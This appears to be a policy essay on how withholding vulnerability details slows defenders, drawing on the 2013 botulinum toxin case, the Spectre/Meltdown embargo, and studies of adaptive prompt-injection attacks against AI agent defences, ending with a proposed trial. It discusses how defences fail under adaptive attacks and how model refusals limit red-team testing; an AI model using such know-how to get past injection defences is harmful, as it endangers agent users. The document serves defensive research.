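Vetting recipients takes a startup's staff a few weeks, but it can delay other people for far longer. Defenders who are waiting for a decision or have been refused may be unable to find out whether their own systems are at risk. In the clearest case, from biology, a laboratory's caution kept officials unaware for at least two years that their emergency stockpile already contained a treatment.

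### A toxin that already had a treatment

Botulinum toxin, which bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. Scientists had found seven types by 1970, and all of them have antitoxins. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, from bacteria that had infected a baby. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* explains that none of the seven standard antitoxins worked when the team tested them in mice. The team left the toxin's gene sequence out of its two papers because it feared that someone could use the sequence to make the toxin before a treatment existed. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* made an exception to its rules and planned to publish the sequence once there was an antitoxin.

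Government scientists mainly wanted the bacteria, so that they could test the antitoxins in the national stockpile. NPR (2014) reconstructed their attempts to get them, partly from emails it obtained under California's public records law. The table also includes what happened later:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asks for the strain |
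| May 2012 | Officials from several agencies meet Arnon and ask for it again |
| September 2012 | An official at the National Institutes of Health writes that he may have to "declare defeat" |
| October 2013 | The papers appear without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the strain |
| December 2014 | A team led by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the genome |
| June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin report that an existing antitoxin neutralises the toxin |

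Korch (2014), writing for the US health department in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, said that the government "did not recommend withholding the gene sequence". It had not seen the manuscripts and had no power to approve them. The journal's editors, however, had written that the authors "received approval" to publish without the sequence after consulting federal agencies, and the state health department had told reporters that those agencies had asked for the omission. The state health department withdrew its statement, and Arnon had already written in an email that no such recommendation existed. According to Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery*, the journal's deputy editor said that the editors would have been uncomfortable with the omission without the agencies' views. The misunderstanding may therefore have affected the outcome,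 which is a reason for researchers to get official advice in writing.

For at least two years, officials didn't know whether their stockpile would protect anyone from the toxin. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, told NPR that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories around the world recognise the toxin in patients. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, couldn't check whether this one was new. The FDA's team eventually had to sequence the genome again. Rummel co-wrote its paper, *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060* (Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, 2014).

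Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the Californians had used an older, weaker antitoxin. Another laboratory with a newer one could have noticed the difference quickly. California's decision to withhold the sequence until there was an antitoxin was therefore partly self-defeating, because other laboratories needed the strain to discover that one already existed.

Nobody can know whether an attacker would have used the sequence. The delay probably didn't harm any patients. Dover, Barash and colleagues (2021), in *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh*, still knew of no other strain that makes the toxin, and doctors would have treated a patient with the stockpiled antitoxin anyway. But there was some basis for the original alarm. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019), in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, note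 that this toxin takes about 500 times as much antitoxin to neutralise as the common type A, so one vial might not be enough for some patients. Two of the discoverers co-wrote that paper, so they had some interest in showing that the toxin was unusual. If the paper's finding is right, it was even more important to test the stockpile early.

Paul Keim, the former chair of the US biosecurity board, thought the journal was right to leave out the sequence, but argued that the team could have shared it in confidence and sent out the strain sooner, perhaps even before publication. In a commentary that CIDRAP summarises, he suggested that in future cases a neutral third party could hold the data, or the authors could agree to a release deadline. Either would have helped here, since the delay came mostly from one laboratory's reluctance to share. Arnon's practical worry was that anyone could request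 the sequence from his department under the public records law. The same concern applies to AI, so a researcher who gives a payload to a public body should ask whether that body could be forced to release it.

### Left out of the Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws kept under embargo for 216 days, could let a program read memory it shouldn't be able to access. Intel coordinated the response. Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities* reports that Intel told only companies that could help it improve users' security about the flaws. CERT/CC similarly advises sorting recipients by what they would do with the information, but Intel applied that criterion narrowly.

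Researchers alerted Intel to the flaws in June 2017, according to The Register's *Amazon* (2018). *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (Gleixner, 2019) gives a timeline of what followed from the Linux developers' perspective. Microsoft and Apple heard about the flaws in August. Red Hat and SUSE, which sell versions of Linux, heard in September but couldn't discuss the flaws with each other. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said in a conference talk covered by eWeek that the companies therefore produced different fixes for a problem they would normally have solved together. He also said that Intel never told Oracle and kept out Debian, a widely used free version of Linux. News of the flaws broke on 3 January 2018, six days before the planned date.

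| Who | Warning before 3 January | What happened to the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud service | Enough to start installing workarounds in December | Nearly all its servers had protection that day |
| Maintainers of Linux's code for Intel and AMD processors | Part of Meltdown in October, Spectre on 21 December | They merged the Meltdown fix during December, but had three competing Spectre fixes, "all broken" |
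| FreeBSD, a free operating system | Late December | The fix for one release was still in public testing in March |
| DragonFly BSD, a smaller relative | None | Fixes within about 48 hours |
| DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company | Days at most | It finished restarting its servers on 17 April |

Amazon's dates come from The Register and AWS's *Processor Speculative Execution Research Disclosure* (2018). In *Response to Meltdown and Spectre*, FreeBSD's security officer, Tetlow (2018), blamed the late notice, writing that "our ability to provide fixes is delayed". FreeBSD's *Call for Testing* (2018) shows that work on the fixes was continuing two months later. Intel also did not tell US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, until the news was public. Reuters (2018) reports that Intel saw no need to tell the authorities because hackers hadn't used the flaws.

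The contrast between Amazon and DigitalOcean overstates how much exclusion delayed DigitalOcean. DigitalOcean's *A Message About Intel Security Findings* explains that the company thought its setup was safe from Meltdown and was waiting for Spectre fixes, which were immature for everyone. Intel withdrew one update because it made machines unstable. Some of the three and a half months would have passed no matter how early DigitalOcean had heard.

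Sherrill (2018), in *Intel vulnerability discussion*, argued that if a developer could fix DragonFly in about two days, he could have done so almost six months earlier. That may be true, but by January he could work from published details, and secrecy had been protecting DragonFly's users until then. A better measure of the harm from restricted sharing is how long users were exposed after publication, which was about two days for DragonFly and more than two months for some FreeBSD users.

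*The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) describes a conference panel at which Kees Cook, a security engineer at Google, defended the embargo. He thought that Intel had handled the notices badly but that secrecy had worked, because a leak in July would have left everyone without fixes for months. Google had found the flaws, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but he seems right about the effect of a July leak. Andrew Huang, who designs hardware, replied that governments were probably watching the channels insiders used and learned of the flaws when the insiders did. In that case, he said, open collaboration would have worked better.

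Intel was able to include more people and still keep an embargo. When a related flaw called Foreshadow became public in August 2018, Linux's developers had heard in advance and worked on the fixes together, and Kroah-Hartman said that Intel had improved. The Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* describes a process that lets developers add an expert at any time, unless the company that reported the flaw objects within five working days. For an injection that works on several developers' agents, the equivalent would be a private channel shared by their engineers. Keeping the engineers apart might prevent a leak, but it could also produce several defences with different weaknesses.

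### Why defenders need attacks that adapt

An engineer can test an injection filter on a fixed list of known attacks and count how many get through. A real attacker whose first attempt fails will try something else, so in an adaptive test a person or program rewrites the attack based on how the defence responds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that 12 defences failed against adaptive attackers, though most had looked almost perfect in fixed tests.

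Newer studies reach similar conclusions. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences on five models and found that fixed tests often exaggerate protection. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well in fixed tests. That figure comes from 40 cases selected for being vulnerable, so it doesn't mean half of all attacks would work. In November 2026, *MetaPI* reported that none of the existing defences it tested kept an agent both secure and useful.

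A collection of payloads is a fixed test, even if only vetted recipients can get it. Withholding one payload therefore shouldn't delay a developer of defences very much, but withholding a good payload generator could. Researchers have published several methods for building generators, but other teams may not be able to use them. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defence whose developers tried to test it with another team's published attack tool. For most combinations of model and defence, the tool made no progress at all. The developers sensibly didn't count this as evidence that the defence worked, and claimed only that it resists fixed attacks. Some help from the tool's makers might have been more useful to them than many more payloads.

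The safeguards of ordinary AI models can also hinder defenders. When the *MetaPI* team used a GPT model to write injections, only 29% of its attacks succeeded, because the model often refused to write them. Criminals can use a model without those safeguards, so a defender who tests only with a safeguarded model will underestimate what criminals can do.

Some newer defences check an agent's actions from outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to test them and treats their resistance to strong adaptive attacks as an open question. The attacker in these tests knows the defence's rules, and the targets are defences that outsiders can obtain or rebuild. A company that keeps its filter secret may therefore delay the discovery that the filter doesn't work.

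### Four kinds of delay

Restricted sharing can slow defenders in four ways, and each has a different remedy:

| What takes longer | Publishing the defence | Sharing test results | Admitting more recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that a problem exists | Helps everyone | Helps anyone who sees the results | Helps only those admitted |
| Reproducing the problem | Helps little | May make it unnecessary | Helps most |
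| Building a defence | Saves the work, if the published defence suits the system | Helps if defenders can test each draft | Helps, especially if recipients can work together |
| Checking others' claims | Lets outsiders test the defence | Helps if outsiders trust the tester | Helps if critics are among them |

Most companies that run agents suffer mainly from the first delay. Divio, a small hosting company outside the Spectre embargo, switched its customers' websites to read-only mode once it heard about the flaws, and didn't need to reproduce them first. Similarly, a public warning with advice on settings would give a company with an email agent most of what it needs.

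Reproducing an attack matters more to the people who repair models and build filters. If the researcher runs the attack for them and reports a score, they can learn whether they have a problem, but building a defence may take 20 drafts. With the payload on their own machines, they might test all 20 in a day. At a week per test, a testing service would take almost five months, and limits on the number of tests would make the delay worse. Developers who are building a defence therefore have the strongest case for receiving a copy.

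Checking claims requires far fewer recipients. Once the CDC had the bacteria, it and one university overturned the belief that no antitoxin worked. Similarly, one or two independent laboratories could check a withheld attack and publish their conclusions. Sharing the attack with so few would add little to the risk of a leak. The checkers should include someone with reason to doubt the claim.

### How fast do attackers use what they read?

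Wider sharing may also help attackers before anyone can install a fix. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) presents data from the Zero Day Clock, a dataset of how soon attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws. The median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to zero for those disclosed in 2025 and 2026.

The data cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited, so the data don't show that attackers exploit a typical flaw on the day it becomes public. Recent years also look faster than they are, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 can't yet have gone two years before its first attack. Many of the zeros are flaws that attackers were already using before publication, so publication didn't give them the idea, and longer secrecy would have left their victims uninformed.

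Several other measurements appear in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026):

- Householder and colleagues found public exploit code for about 4% of 75,807 flaws. The median time before the code appeared was 2 days and the mean was 91, so exploit code tends to appear either almost at once or much later.
- Charrier and Weiner studied 138 flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and that attackers used. The average time to exploitation was five days, and attackers had used 97 of the flaws before a fix was available.
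- Bilge and Dumitras identified 18 flaws that attackers had been using secretly, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

The last result is the best evidence for both sides. Secrecy left some victims unaware of attacks for ten months, but publication let many more attackers start attacking. A published prompt injection could spread faster than an ordinary exploit, since anyone can copy the text.

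However, disclosing more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to more attacks. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied what happened after Anthropic gave the first partners in Project Glasswing early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Compared with Chinese technology companies, which couldn't use the model, the partners more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch, and the number exploited didn't change. But these companies mostly found flaws in code they could repair themselves, so the result supports finding and fixing flaws faster but provides little evidence about publishing unfixed ones.

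Mosk also found that restricted access led outside researchers, who didn't have the model, to change targets. Those who had previously worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. If developers keep the best attacks on their agents to themselves, outside researchers may similarly move to other agents. That would help those agents' users but leave fewer independent people checking the biggest products.

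Fast exploitation is a reason both to delay publishing a payload until there is a fix and to warn more defenders privately. Suppose a defender needs B days to install a defence, gets N days' warning before publication, and faces attackers who need A days after publication to strike. The defender is exposed for B − N − A days, or not at all if the result is negative. If B is 30 and there is no warning, the defender is exposed for 10 days when attackers need 20 days to strike, and for 30 days when they strike at once. Two weeks' warning would reduce the 30 days to 16. The warning should contain the defence but, where possible, leave out the payload, to limit the damage from a leak.

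### A study that could measure the delay

Nobody seems to have measured how much restricted sharing delays people who defend AI agents. Mosk's study comes closest, but it is about access to a model. The evidence that deadlines speed up patching is about vendors who already have the details.

An institute that holds withheld injections could test whether restricting them delays defensive work. Suppose 60 organisations with similar agents pass its vetting. All immediately get a warning, an explanation of the attack and the best available defence. A random half also get the payloads at once, while the others wait 90 days. The institute records when each team reproduces the attack, when it deploys a defence, and how long it takes to check a claim about someone else's filter. Every two weeks, testers attack all 60 agents with adaptive injections that neither group has seen. They also check that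 the agents can still do their normal work, because an agent could resist every attack by refusing all tasks.

The difference between the groups would measure the delay caused by withholding the payloads alone. The experiment wouldn't measure how long people take to learn that a problem exists, because leaving half the organisations unaware of it would be hard to justify. If the time teams need typically varies by about 30 days, 60 teams would be enough to reliably detect a three-week delay, but not a delay of a few days.

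The experiment could miss a real delay if teams in the first group pass on what they learn, or if a developer updates a model that both groups use. The institute could avoid the second problem by choosing agents that run on a fixed version of a downloadable model, but the results might then not apply to closed models. Attacks by real criminals would probably be too rare among 60 organisations to compare. The experiment would help to estimate the harm from leaving defenders uninformed (D in the simple model of withholding), but not the harm that secrecy prevents (A).

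Researchers who already share attacks on request could collect weaker evidence with little extra effort by recording when each recipient applied, received the material and deployed a defence. But early recipients may be better organised than late ones, so comparing the two groups could mislead. Mosk partly avoided this problem because Anthropic's rules had excluded Chinese companies before the model existed. A similar study of agents would need defenders who did not get access for reasons unrelated to their skill, such as an export rule or a full waiting list.
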